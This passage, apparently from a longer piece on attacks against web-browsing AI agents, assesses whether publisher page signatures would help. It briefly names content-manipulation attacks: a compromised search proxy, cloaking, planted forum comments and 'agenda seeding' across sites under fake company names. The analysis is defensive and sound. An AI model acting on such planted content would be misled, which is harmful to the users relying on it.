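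If publishers signed their web pages, an agent could detect changes made by a compromised search proxy or crawling service. Signing wouldn't stop a site from cloaking, since the site could sign both versions. But an agent that kept its signed copy could later prove what the site had served.

Signatures would do little against the other attacks. If Reddit signed a thread, the signature would confirm that a planted comment was in the thread. Someone running an agenda seeding attack could sign all three pages under three different company names, and each signature would be valid.

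An agent can infer very little from a missing signature, because most legitimate pages don't have one and files often lose their credentials when people copy or convert them. Checking a signature takes a fraction of a second, but an agent that preferred signed pages would neglect older material, small organisations and people with good reason to stay anonymous.
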